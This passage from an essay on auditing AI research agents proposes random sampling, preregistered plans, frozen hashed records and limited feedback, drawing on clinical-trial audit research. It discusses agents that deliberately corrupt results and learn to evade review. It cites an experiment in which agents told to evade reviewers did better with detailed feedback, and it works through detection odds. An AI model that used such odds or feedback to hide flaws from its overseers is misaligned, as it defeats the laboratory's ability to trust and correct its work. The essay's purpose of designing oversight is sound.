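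The estimated cost is uncertain too. Barnett and colleagues calculate that auditing 1,824 papers a year funded by the US National Institutes of Health would cost $15.9 million. That is about $8,700 a paper, or one month of an auditor's salary. But they say they assumed one auditor-month for every ten papers, which would make the total about a tenth as large.

The simulation's selection process may apply to real laboratories better than its percentages do. A laboratory that keeps, copies or further trains the agents that report the most improvements is choosing "parents" as the simulation does, and may unintentionally select for carelessness. Including audit results in that choice would counteract this.

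Auditing an agent's entire record, as the simulated auditors do, shows well how that agent behaves but is a poor way to catch a scheme. Suppose 20 differently designed agents each deliver 50 results a month, and one of them corrupts 20 of its own. If the reviewers pick one agent at random and check all its results, they have a 5% chance of picking the corrupt agent and finding about 12 flaws. If they spread the 50 checks across all the agents, they have a 46% chance of finding at least one flaw.

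### Fixing the work, drawing and checking

Before an experiment starts, the agent should file a plan that states what it will measure, how many runs it will do and what it will compare. Without that plan, reviewers can't tell whether the agent chose its measure after seeing the results. Barnett and colleagues cite a project that compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their protocols and found that 58 reported outcomes that differed from those planned.

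When the experiment ends, the laboratory should freeze the result together with its code, data and logs. It can store a hash of each file, a short string computed from the contents that changes if anybody edits them. Queen and colleagues' system does something similar, saving each step of the research with a report and a snapshot of any code. Ding and colleagues point out that the "Robot Scientist" program, which automated yeast experiments in the 2000s, already logged its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form.

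The laboratory should draw the sample only after that. It should draw from both the cluster's list of jobs and the agent's list of results, so that unreported runs can also be selected. Neither the agent nor the team that runs it should learn which items are in the sample until the checks are over. The FDA gives notice of routine inspections, perhaps because its inspectors have to visit people and find their files. Reviewers who work from frozen files don't need to give notice.

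The checks should come before anyone relies on the results. *Addressing researcher fraud* notes that auditors usually arrive after a study is complete, when it is too late to correct the procedures. A laboratory can hold back its 100 decisive results until reviewers randomly select 40 to check, then release the other 60 and keep the 40 until they pass. According to the same article, academics who are asked to audit will probably produce something closer to peer review than to an examination of documents. Reviewers therefore need a list of records to open, and should note what each one contained.

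A second person should confirm any serious accusation before the laboratory acts on it. At the FDA, the inspector recommends a verdict, and a separate office that knows more about the trial makes the final decision. McGuire and colleagues found that the office upheld only eight of inspectors' 26 recommendations for official action. If penalties have to be many times the agent's gain, the laboratory shouldn't impose them on a first impression.

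### Who should learn what the audit found

People who use a result need to know if it failed an audit. Seife identified 57 published trials in which the FDA had found serious violations at one or more sites, including false information in 22 of the trials. Only three of the 78 articles that came from these trials mentioned the violations. For 59 of the articles, the inspection had ended at least six months before publication, so there was usually time to disclose the violations. Seife found no later corrections or retractions that acknowledged them.

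Other researchers then build on the flawed work. *Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature* examined 26 published studies whose data European inspectors had found unreliable. Half of them had at least 135 citations, and half had appeared in at least five meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. A laboratory can avoid this by attaching each audit finding to the result and alerting everyone whose work lists that result as an input. The frozen files contain the links needed to identify those people.

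Deciding what to tell the agent is harder. Feedback can improve honest work. *Effectiveness of data auditing as a tool to reinforce good research*, a study in Singapore, concluded that audits made researchers more aware of good practice and more likely to follow it. But that study covered how researchers manage their data, and they presumably had little to gain from evasion. An agent with something to gain can use feedback to learn what reviewers miss. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents told to evade review succeeded about twice as often when they received detailed comments as when they received only a rejection.

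A laboratory can estimate roughly whether detailed feedback is worthwhile. Suppose the feedback prevents 30 honest flaws a month, but also teaches the agent enough to cut a check's sensitivity to deliberate flaws from 60% to 30%. With 50 random checks, the chance of catching a scheme of 20 flaws falls from 46% to 26%. If an undetected scheme does as much harm as 1,000 honest flaws, the feedback is worthwhile only if the chance of the agent attempting a scheme that month is below about 15%. For a scheme ten times as harmful, the limit is 1.5%.

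The laboratory can keep much of the benefit by explaining the rule but not how reviewers check for violations. For example, it might tell the agent that both methods in a comparison must get the same amount of tuning, without mentioning that a reviewer noticed the problem by counting jobs in the log. If it sends this guidance to every agent, none of them can tell from it whose work the reviewers examined.

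Whether the laboratory should announce its audit rate depends on the penalty it can impose. If it can make an agent lose nine times what the agent would gain from a flaw, a chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter the agent. With 40 checks on the decisive results, the chance of catching a flaw there is 24%, so the laboratory gains by announcing it. The chance for the other results is 0.7%, so the laboratory should say only that it checks some of them. An agent that knew the figure would see how little it risked by putting its flaws there.

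The laboratory should also keep the findings of one kind of check out of the agent's feedback, to help staff notice if the agent learns to pass the ordinary checks. The 40 hours a month needed for ten random four-hour checks would be enough for five eight-hour checks instead, or 60 a year, with findings that go only to the laboratory's staff.
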